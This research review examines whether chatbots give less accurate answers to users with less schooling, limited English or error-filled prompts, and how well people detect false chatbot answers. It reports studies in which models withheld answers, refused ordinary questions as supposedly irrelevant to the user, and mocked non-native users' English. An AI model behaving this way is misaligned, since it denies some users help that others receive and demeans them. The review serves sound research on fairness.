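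The chatbots in these two experiments all date from 2024, and current ones may lose less accuracy when lay people write the prompts. Both experiments report their main results for users as a whole, so they show that lay people's prompts can greatly reduce accuracy, but they don't show whether people with less schooling lose more of it. The Dutch web tests give some reason to expect that they would, because the education gap there was widest on tasks that required people to work out what a decision depended on. Deciding which symptoms to mention is a similar problem.

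Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger experiment, may add to this. According to its registration, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short descriptions of an illness and guessed the cause and the urgency. They then used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Four models and 33 physicians worked on the same descriptions. Because everyone answered twice, the design can show how much the chatbot changed each person's judgement, which Bean and colleagues' design could not. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The researchers recruited people with a good record on a survey website and excluded anyone who answered "don't know", so the sample probably includes few of the people who struggle most, which limits what the trial can show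 about inequality.

### Whether newer models still care about wording

A prompt can fail because it leaves out a fact, but it can also fail with all the facts included if the model is sensitive to how the prompt is written. If people with less schooling make more spelling mistakes or use less standard phrasing, this sensitivity would make the answers they get less accurate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one typing error into a tenth of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. The error was either a neighbouring key ("expkains") or two swapped letters ("meltde"). These are the shares of correct answers:

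| Model | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 came out almost two years after GPT-4o but handled typos hardly any better. In its standard mode, its performance dropped slightly more than GPT-4o's when typos came from hitting the wrong key, and slightly less when letters were swapped. When it reasoned at length, its performance dropped more than GPT-4o's for both kinds of typo. Zhu and colleagues studied smaller models whose workings they could inspect, and they trace the problem to the way models read text in fragments. A misspelling breaks a word into unusual fragments, which draw the model's processing away from the rest of the question. Running a spell-checker first did not reliably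 fix the problem.

People's own mistakes are probably less harmful than the errors Zhu and colleagues tested. Those errors were placed at random and affected one word in ten, which means two or three in a 27-word prompt. People misspell words in predictable ways, and "restauraunt" must appear many times in the text models learn from. In the arithmetic questions, the failures came mainly from damaged numbers, and no reader can recover a wrong digit from the context. Adding chatty words like "um" and "you know" did almost no harm, at least in the open models tested.

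Whether rewording a question matters, as opposed to misspelling it, depends on the model. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning, and measured how far each model's score fell on the most harmful version of each kind of change. Rephrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points, but lowered GPT-5's, on its lowest reasoning setting, by 5.66. Word-level errors, such as typos and wrongly split words, lowered the two models' scores by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively, about as much as they lowered the scores of far smaller open models. Romanou and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that the problem goes away as models get larger.

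Both experiments, however, used GPT-4o to rephrase the prompts, and it writes smooth, standard English. They therefore provide little evidence about how a model handles a regional dialect or a rambling account from someone who is frightened. They also gave the model no information about the user. Some studies find that models answer worse when told that the user has little education, which would be a fault in the model even if everyone wrote identical prompts.

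People are more likely to go wrong by adding details one at a time. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which every model did about 30% worse when it received a task in pieces over several messages than when it received everything at once. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between how people express themselves and how a model tuned to the average user interprets them. Rewriting the scattered messages into one complete request recovered much of the loss, so the models were capable of the tasks. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that leading models still had this weakness in spring 2026. When they trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would have responded to the complete request, the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

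Until the products people use have such training, anyone who learns halfway through a conversation that some fact matters should probably start a new one and put everything in the first message. The woman with the court papers, for example, would open a new conversation and mention the federal court from the start, instead of adding it to the one where she already got the answer of thirty days. This takes no special vocabulary, but people have to know that it helps, and experienced users are more likely to have learned this. Bassignana and colleagues collected single requests without the surrounding conversations, so it's unknown whether people of lower status are more likely to supply details piecemeal.

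## Whether AI gives some groups worse answers

Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question about a federal court deadline, in exactly the same words. One has mentioned that she is an attorney, the other that she left school at sixteen and cleans offices. If the cleaner gets a worse answer, the cause is the model, and a lesson in prompting would not help because she has already asked the question properly. The model makes errors more likely in the answers she receives, and she is unlikely to find out because she never sees the attorney's answer.

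A model can pick up clues about a person from what they say about themselves, their spelling and phrasing, or details the product has stored from earlier conversations. Researchers have mostly tested direct statements because these are the easiest to control. They keep the question fixed and change the description of the person asking.

### Invented biographies and exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. It used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies described people such as Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate; Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist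 from Mumbai with shaky English; Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and little English. For comparison, the models also answered every question without a biography.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated people and for non-native English speakers. Results on the science questions were more mixed, and GPT-4's slightly lower accuracy for less educated people could be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for people with both little schooling and little English.

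Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording that differed only in schooling. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
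| Science | GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Science | Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Misconceptions | Claude Opus | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Misconceptions | GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Misconceptions | Llama 3-8B | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Only Claude's results here clearly fit the paper's title. GPT-4's scores hardly moved with these biographies, but its science score fell significantly, to about 94%, with another set of low-education biographies, so the wording of the biography matters too. Llama lost between 12 and 23 points on the science questions with any biography, including the educated American's, and on the misconception questions it did best for the Iranian with little schooling. The extra text seems to have disrupted its answers whoever it described.

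Claude lost some points by declining to pick an answer. It did so 10.9% of the time for foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Neither trait alone had this effect. The rate was 3.01% for Americans with little schooling and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for all users. When Alexei asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question had nothing to do with the fishing, cars and village life he had mentioned.

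The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% of its responses to highly educated users. Sometimes Claude imitated the person's broken English. In one such reply, Claude correctly told Alexei that the answer was a bar graph and added "da?".

A refusal is less dangerous than a confabulation, but it still denies people a benefit that other users of the same product get.

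The experiment shows that a model can treat people differently, but not how often this happens in real use. A model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these probably exaggerate stereotypes. Few people mention personal details, such as that they fish, before asking a science question. All the questions were in English, and all three models are more than two years old.

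### What newer models do

Later experiments changed the biographies and questions as well as the models, so they are not exact replications. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added descriptions of invented askers before questions from five factual question sets and instructed the models to answer objectively. With three Claude models, it varied the asker's apparent reading level. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 41% of biomedical questions correctly for advanced readers and 31% for beginners. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 52% and 51% correctly, and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant difference on any of the five sets.

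There was still a gap on expert-level science questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% for advanced readers and 49% for beginners. But the sample beginner is "a young student", so the comparison may reflect how models treat children more than how they treat adults with little schooling. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, however, the models tended to be more accurate for a pupil than for a specialist.

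The user's attitude mattered far more than their reading level on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 31.5% correctly when given no user biography, 16% when the biography described a sceptic who wanted proof of everything, and 14.5% when it described someone who believes whatever they read. So people who admit to not checking facts and people who insist on checking them may both get more wrong answers or refusals.

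Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding a biography unrelated to the question changed whether the answer was correct. In 868, the model said it lacked knowledge that it had shown without the biography. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. One model would not tell a user described as a professional swimmer from Colombia who invented the hovercraft. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from withheld answers, as with Claude in the earlier study.

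Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested three openly available models with 18 stated identities, including a high-school, a college and a PhD education. Factual accuracy varied more with education than with religion, race, career, age or gender, but the differences were small. On TruthfulQA, the scores for individual identities were on average no more than about 1.5 points from the mean of all 18. This measure gives the size of the differences but not their direction, so it does not show whether people with less education got worse answers.

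Much larger gaps appear in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test in which simulated users gave tasks to nine AI agents that operate a computer. The average completion score was 0.50 out of 1 for expert users, 0.45 for practical users, 0.41 for young users and 0.40 for older users, compared with 0.69 for the original instruction. Within a single model, scores for the best- and worst-served groups differed by 0.10 to 0.13, nearly as much as the best and worst models' scores differed for the same group. But the simulated users also worded their requests differently, so the test cannot separate unequal treatment from differences in prompting skill. An older user's lower score, for example, may come from a vaguer request.

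### Spelling, style and dialect

Most people don't tell a chatbot who they are, but their writing may reveal something about them. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors or extra spaces to some messages, to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, and made others hesitant, or colourful and dramatic. They then asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a specialised medical model whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive further medical resources.

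All of these changes shifted the advice, but dramatic wording did the most harm. It raised the rate at which models changed their recommendation about managing at home by about 13 percentage points, and typing errors raised it by about 7. A changed recommendation is not always worse, so the researchers also counted errors that left patients with too little care. On managing at home, dramatic wording raised the rate of these errors by 5.9 points, hesitant wording by 2.3 and typing errors by 1.8. Typing errors had no significant effect on such errors in the other two recommendations. The features most closely linked to schooling were therefore among the least harmful. The models tested are old. A model also rewrote the messages to make them hesitant or dramatic, and real anxious patients may write differently.

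*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on writing tasks such as letters, summaries and edits. A model translated real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency, and 34 openly available models answered 5,000 of the translations. Spelling mistakes in the prompt did not reappear in the answer, but weak organisation and a limited vocabulary did. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's English, on a four-point scale, was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential aspect would therefore improve the answer about as much as using a model a hundred times larger.

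Only part of that is unequal treatment. One of the two most influential aspects was "content", and prompts at its lowest level were vague and lacked relevant detail, which a better prompt would fix. The other was spelling, punctuation and formatting, where the same request seems to get a slightly worse answer because of how it looks. The scores come from another model, which agreed only moderately with human raters, and they measure the quality of the writing more than whether an answer is true.

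Evidence about dialect is weaker still. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research showing that models attach racial stereotypes to African American English. This is a reason to expect unequal answers, but it doesn't establish how often models give wrong answers to people who use the dialect.

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of social class directly, but only on style, in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities concerned with poverty and frugality, and from communities for pastimes such as golf and sailing. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text to complete, and compared the results with the originals on 94 features of language. The models adapted only slightly to the writer's style. When told the writer's class, they exaggerated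 the differences, using shorter words than lower-status writers and longer words than upper-status writers. In a follow-up with one model, Gemma, longer extracts brought its style closer to that of upper-status writers than to that of lower-status writers.

The class labels are rough, because playing golf or being frugal doesn't reliably indicate how much money someone has. Still, the results suggest that models react much more strongly to a stated background than to one implied by a person's writing. If the same is true of accuracy, experiments that give models a user's biography overestimate the effect on people who never describe themselves.

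### Simpler answers and worse answers

A chatbot that notices signs of little schooling may reasonably use plainer words. "You have 21 days, counting from the day after you got the papers" would serve the woman with the court papers well. An equally plain answer that left out the need to send the other side a copy would serve her badly, and one that said thirty days would be even worse. A test that scores only style, or only overall quality, cannot distinguish these answers.

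Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, did separate them, with much newer models. They took 60 low-risk health questions, such as the age limits for the HPV vaccine, and phrased each in English and Chinese, formally and casually, and with and without the medical terms and clear structure that suggest a well-informed patient. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered every version. Two medically trained members of the team checked 230 answers and found no factual errors.

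However, all five models left out more substance, such as warning signs and next steps, when the wording suggested a poorly informed patient. These answers scored 0.08 to 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale that penalised missing information but not plain language. The choice of model mattered much more, as Llama 3.3 scored 0.79 points lower on average than DeepSeek V4 Pro. But omissions are hard to catch by cross-checking, because the answer contains no false sentence to look up.

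Finding no errors in 230 answers suggests that errors were rare, probably below about 1.3%, but it gives no way to compare groups. The questions were also deliberately safe, and people may fare less equally on harder ones. The experiment also found no general penalty for using Chinese. The effect of language depended on the model, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen did not do better in Chinese. That result is about missing information, not confabulation, and it covers two languages with plenty of text for models to learn from. Speakers of smaller languages could well be worse off.

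Simplifying an answer does not have to make it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues removed irrelevant personal details from each question before the model answered it. They then had the model reword the answer for a high-school or a PhD reader, and checked that the meaning had not changed. The two versions differed substantially in reading level but only slightly in accuracy. When the researchers merely mentioned the person's education in the prompt, accuracy varied more, yet reading level hardly changed on two of the three question sets.

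### Why it might happen

Personal details in a question seem to change which answer the model gives, even though it has the same information. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from Llama 3.3's internal activity whether an answer was true. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time for every identity, while the accuracy of the model's actual answers differed by up to 3.8 points between identities. Removing irrelevant personal details from the question also shrank the differences between identities by an average of 77% across four tests.

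It is less clear why the details have this effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible, because people tend to see non-native speakers as less intelligent and competent, and models can learn that prejudice from text people have written. This would fit Claude's mock dialect, but none of these experiments tested the explanation by changing the training data.

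The same researchers also suspect that the human ratings used in training are part of the cause. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to repeat misconceptions to people who seem uninformed. The TruthfulQA results give this some support, because GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users only on that test, whose questions are designed to elicit false answers. But this does not explain why Claude refused to answer Alexei. The researchers suggest that training may also discourage a model from answering when it might mislead someone. A direct test would compare the same model before and after it learned from ratings.

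Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, showed that this kind of training can at least reduce the problem. They trained two small models on 500 examples that favoured correct answers over ones swayed by irrelevant personal details. In one model, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage. In the other, the advantage shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4.

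Their main experiment tested the effect of stored personal details, which many chatbots now carry from one conversation to the next. They gave 15 models a test of understanding emotions, along with a profile of either a wealthy, well-connected user or one facing hardship. The correct answers should not depend on who is asking. Six models scored significantly higher with the privileged profile, and one scored significantly higher with the disadvantaged profile. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.9% with no profile, 81.6% with the privileged one and 76.6% with the disadvantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with the privileged one and 77.4% with the disadvantaged one, so most of its drop came from having any profile at all.

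This is good experimental evidence that stored details can produce unequal answers, although it doesn't explain why models react to them as they do. It also means that even a neutral prompt may reach the model with a profile of the user attached. Evidence from real accounts is less specific. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste identical questions into their own accounts. The answers varied more than when the researchers sent the questions to the same models without user history. On one medical question, users between them received all four possible answers. But the researchers recruited by race and gender, not by education, and only four of their 13 questions had a correct answer, so the study cannot show whether less educated users received more wrong answers.

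## Who can spot a false answer

Users between them received all four answers to one medical question, so some of them must have been given a wrong one. Unless they looked it up, they had to recognise the error from the answer itself. Measuring who is good at this is harder than it sounds, because someone who distrusts every answer will catch every error without any skill.

### Scepticism and skill

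Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that dates from the middle of the last century, separates skill from suspicion by counting mistakes in both directions. The *hit rate* is the share of false answers that a reader flags as false. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true answers that the reader wrongly flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models deciding when to act, gives the standard formula for *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

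**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. Someone who flags the same share of true answers as of false ones has a d′ of zero, whether that share is a tenth or nearly all.

Suppose a nurse and her brother each read 100 chatbot answers about medicines, 10 of which are false.

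| | Nurse | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| True answers flagged | 9 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1 | 0.84 − 0 ≈ 0.8 |
| Flagged answers that really are false | 8 of 17 | 8 of 53 |

Both miss two errors, so they would score the same on a test that counted only errors caught. But the brother also doubts half of the correct answers. He must either look up all 53 answers he doubts or throw away 45 correct ones, and either is a serious problem for someone short of time.

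The nurse and her brother differ in sensitivity and also in their *criterion*, the amount of doubt at which each flags an answer. If she became as suspicious as he is and flagged half of the true answers, she would catch about 98% of the false ones. If he reduced his false alarms to nine, the same number as hers, he would catch only about three in ten false answers.

Trust in a chatbot seems mostly to change people's criterion, meaning how readily they accept an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that people who trusted the chatbot more gave more accurate answers when it was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong, which is what a shift in the criterion would produce. Digital literacy helped people find the correct answer when the chatbot misled them. Some of that benefit may have come from looking things up rather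 than from spotting the false answer, because the experiment was about verifying answers.

### How well people do in experiments

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested almost only the ability to spot false answers. The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, showed each of them 40 questions with a chatbot's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some participants judged GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged GPT-4o on trivia, with instructions not to look anything up. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

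The score for these estimates is how often the person gave the right answer the higher probability, across every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

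On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the chatbot's. They went along with the chatbot 82% of the time. When they overrode it, the answer they rejected was right in 39% of cases, compared with roughly half of all the chatbots' answers, so their doubts were slightly better than random. But their replacements were right only 33% of the time, so on average they would have done better to keep the chatbot's answer.

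Those figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the chatbots were right half the time, people overrode about 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. The probability ratings give nearly the same value. The nurse's sceptical brother, with a d′ of 0.8, would have been much better than the average participant at telling wrong answers from right ones.

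In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 participants 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each problem before answering, and then rate their confidence. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. On the same pairwise measure they scored 0.62, and 36 of them did no better than chance.

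People were rating their own final answers, but these were often the same as ChatGPT's. About 59% of participants described an approach that the researchers classed as high trust, which often meant pasting in the question and accepting the reply. As a group they solved an average of 13.0 problems, slightly fewer than the 13.7 ChatGPT averaged alone.

People can have as much trouble detecting flaws in their own reasoning as in an AI's. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues had 207 people solve the problems unaided and 245 solve them with ChatGPT. The unaided group scored 0.61 at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.62.

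### Schooling or knowledge of the subject

General schooling may help people spot false answers by teaching them to read closely and question what they read. Alternatively, only knowledge of the particular subject may help, in which case a historian would be no better than a plumber at judging an answer about tax.

Neither of these experiments tests the first claim directly. Steyvers and colleagues reported participants' age and gender but not their education, though they did ask people to rate their own knowledge of each topic. Fernandes and colleagues recorded education and asked about previous experience of the law school test, but they related people's judgement to their scores and their knowledge of AI, not to their education. *The Decision to Verify* measured digital literacy, which tends to go with education but isn't the same thing.

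Still, the second experiment offers some evidence about schooling. About two thirds of the first group, 167 of 246, had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the share among American adults. The problems required careful reasoning about a short passage but no specialist facts, so general education could well have helped. Yet the group scored only 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. People without degrees might have scored lower still, but a degree clearly wasn't enough to make someone a reliable judge.

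There is better evidence that subject knowledge helps people spot false answers, though much of it is self-reported. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One said that with something they were already researching, "I realize it's making an incorrect point". Another sometimes noticed an error from the style, because it was "a weird way to say it". Noticing odd phrasing doesn't require subject knowledge, but a fluent chatbot rarely produces any.

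Transcripts of real conversations fit this account. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) found failures that only detailed analysis could identify, partly because users didn't notice the errors and complain. It suggests that users were more likely to spot mistakes and object in a field where answers are easy to verify and most users are experts. That comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from that of easy verification, since an expert whose program crashes learns of the error without having to spot it.

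People without the relevant knowledge also judged chatbot answers poorly in two experiments. Steyvers and colleagues tested participants on exam subjects that most were unlikely to have studied, and the participants gained nothing by overriding the chatbot. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public were hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from those a chatbot had suggested. Neither experiment included specialists for comparison, so the results do not show how much better a specialist would do.

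The two claims also overlap. People who stay longer in school learn something about more subjects, so they will more often happen to know enough to doubt an answer. Schooling may also help people spot errors that can be found without outside facts. If a chatbot gives a deadline of thirty days in one paragraph and twenty-one in another, a patient reader can catch the contradiction without knowing any law. But the woman with the court papers received one clear, consistent answer, which she could have believed even with a doctorate in chemistry.

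Education probably helps even less because people mostly ask chatbots for information they don't have, so they tend to ask about the subjects where they are worst at judging the reply. A paralegal who would catch a wrong filing date may well be asking about a rash, where she is less likely to notice an error. The main exception is specialists who use chatbots for their own work, which should give people with professional jobs an advantage, at least while they are working.

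A study could separate the effect of schooling from that of subject knowledge by showing people with different levels of education the same mix of true and false answers in several subjects, testing their knowledge of each subject beforehand, and comparing the groups' sensitivity (d′), or how well they tell true answers from false ones. If education still predicted sensitivity among people who knew equally little about a subject, schooling in general would be helping. On present evidence, subject knowledge is the more likely explanation, and the effect of schooling by itself is unknown.

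### How people say they notice

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, used an online questionnaire with mostly open questions to ask 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew about confabulations and 68% said they had encountered one. When these people described how they had recognised it, 58% mentioned the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense", and another that they were "inconsistent or simply wrong".

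About 14% of participants didn't know whether they had ever received a confabulation, and one commented, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A further 18% said they had never encountered one, but they may have received none or believed them all. Some participants first learned about confabulations from an example in the questionnaire, and one wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

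People can describe only the errors they caught, so poor quality would look like a good warning sign in such a survey even if half the errors they received were polished and went unnoticed. Ryser and colleagues also recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and didn't compare subgroups, so their results can't show whether people with less schooling notice fewer errors.

Beginners may also misread an error they do notice. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes a study in which novices often took a chatbot's nonsensical replies as signs that it was acting independently rather than as simple mistakes.

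### Long and fluent answers

A person who can't judge the content of an answer has to go by its form. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by having the models explain the same answers at different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasoning, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in the answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on the pairwise measure with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

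This result raises doubts about the common advice to ask a chatbot to explain itself. A specialist may use the explanation to find a faulty step. But readers who didn't know the subject apparently took the extra text as evidence that the answer was right, even though a language model can write 115 words in support of either a right or a wrong answer. They may have done so because a person who can talk at length about a collision between two carts usually knows some physics.

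Students take the ease of reading something as a sign that they have understood it, so feeling that they understand doesn't protect them from a fluent error. Psychologists noticed this tendency long before chatbots. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reviews research on learning, including a 2005 study by Koriat and Bjork, which found that people are strongly overconfident when material feels fluent.

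Overconfidence in chatbots and difficulty spotting false answers are partly separate problems. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey put their trust in ChatGPT at "90-95%", which may be about right on average for easy questions. But someone who is 92% confident in every answer can't tell which ones to doubt, so their d′ is zero.

### Knowing about AI

If people misjudge chatbots because they don't know how chatbots work, learning about AI should improve their judgment. The research so far doesn't test this directly, and two findings that seem relevant need careful interpretation.

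People who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge instead of relying on self-ratings. In one study, 234 American undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then said how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer went with a score 0.05 points lower, so ten more correct answers would predict a score about half a point lower. In another study, of 401 online participants, people with less AI knowledge reported more use of AI tools over the previous six months. The link barely changed when the researchers controlled for scores on a test of history, biology, geography and literature, which suggests that it concerns knowledge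 of AI in particular, not just general knowledge.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a machine could write a love poem are more impressed when it does. The studies don't show that these people also believe more of what chatbots tell them. Participants who knew less about AI rated it as *less* capable, and feared it more, than those who knew more. The link reversed for tasks that people don't associate with distinctly human qualities, and participants who knew more about AI were keener to use it for those. Working out a filing deadline is probably closer to that kind of task than writing a love poem is. In terms of expected loss, the finding is more about how often people use AI than how often they catch its errors, and it may not hold for factual questions at all.

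The second finding is that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI overrate their results with it more. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study thought they had solved 16.5 of the 20 problems, about 3.5 more than they had. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated by more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". In the second study, participants who rated their understanding higher were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

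That goes further than the data. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and it can't show that knowledge causes overconfidence. More importantly, Fernandes and colleagues had people rate their own knowledge of AI instead of testing it, which they acknowledge as a weakness. Self-ratings may be as unreliable here as they were for men's and women's web skills. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to score lower on a five-question test, but the correlation (−0.39) was not significant and there seem to have been only about a dozen students.

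It is also doubtful that ChatGPT made people overconfident. In the second study, which offered a bonus for accurate estimates, people who used ChatGPT estimated their score at 17.1 but got 13.3, while people without it estimated 13.6 and got 9.7. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

Among people working without ChatGPT, the weakest reasoners were especially bad at judging how they had done, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect disappeared among people using ChatGPT, whose scores were much closer together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a commentary on these studies, argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because work done with a chatbot doesn't show how able people are in the way their unaided work usually does. A novice can hand in work that looks like an expert's, so neither the novice nor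 anyone else learns from it what the novice would fail to notice.

### When errors become rare

As chatbots improve, they give people fewer false answers, but the remaining errors can become harder to notice, for two reasons.

The first is arithmetic. The nurse flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones, so when 10% of answers are false, about half of her flags are justified. If a better model cuts the share of false answers to 1%, then out of 1,000 answers she flags 8 of the 10 false ones and 99 of the 990 true ones, and only one flag in thirteen is justified. Most people would get tired of this and start flagging less. If she cuts back until she flags only 1% of true answers, and is still as good at telling true from false, she catches only 42% of the false answers. She then misses about 6 errors per 1,000 answers, compared with 20 under the old model. Her missed errors have fallen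 by a factor of about three and a half, while the chatbot's errors have fallen by a factor of ten.

The errors a human checker looks for can already be very rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which human tutors reviewed messages that an AI called LearnLM had drafted for pupils. The tutors found factual inaccuracies in five of 3,617 drafts, fewer than one in 700. One was a wrong number in a question about common factors, and another was a stray Chinese word for "triangle". The count includes only errors the tutors noticed, so any plausible mistake they missed would have made the AI look more accurate than it was.

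The second reason is that the errors themselves change. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that students could easily identify from convincing but wrong explanations. In one easily identified error, the AI added birds and fish in its feedback on a question about owners of cats and dogs. In one convincing but wrong explanation, the AI discussed which measure of correlation to use but left out that Spearman's also suits ranked data. Only students who already know the statistics can catch that omission, and they don't need the feedback.

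If developers eliminate the crude errors first, the improvement helps readers less than one would expect from the drop in the error rate. Suppose 100 answers contain five absurd errors and five subtle ones. A lay reader catches only the absurd ones, while a specialist also catches four of the subtle ones. If a new model makes only the subtle errors, the error rate halves, but the lay reader still misses five errors and the specialist still misses one. The share of errors caught falls from 50% to zero for the lay reader, but only from 90% to 80% for the specialist.

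Real improvements surely remove some subtle errors too, so the lay reader would gain something. How the mix of obvious and subtle errors has changed from one generation of models to the next is an open question, and experiments with planted errors can't answer it. For *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an openly available model produced 15 answers about the contents of three articles, and all were accurate, so the researchers had to create false ones. They matched these to the true answers in format and level of detail so that participants couldn't rely on superficial cues. Such errors test the harder task of spotting a false answer without those cues, but they don't show how often a real chatbot makes them.

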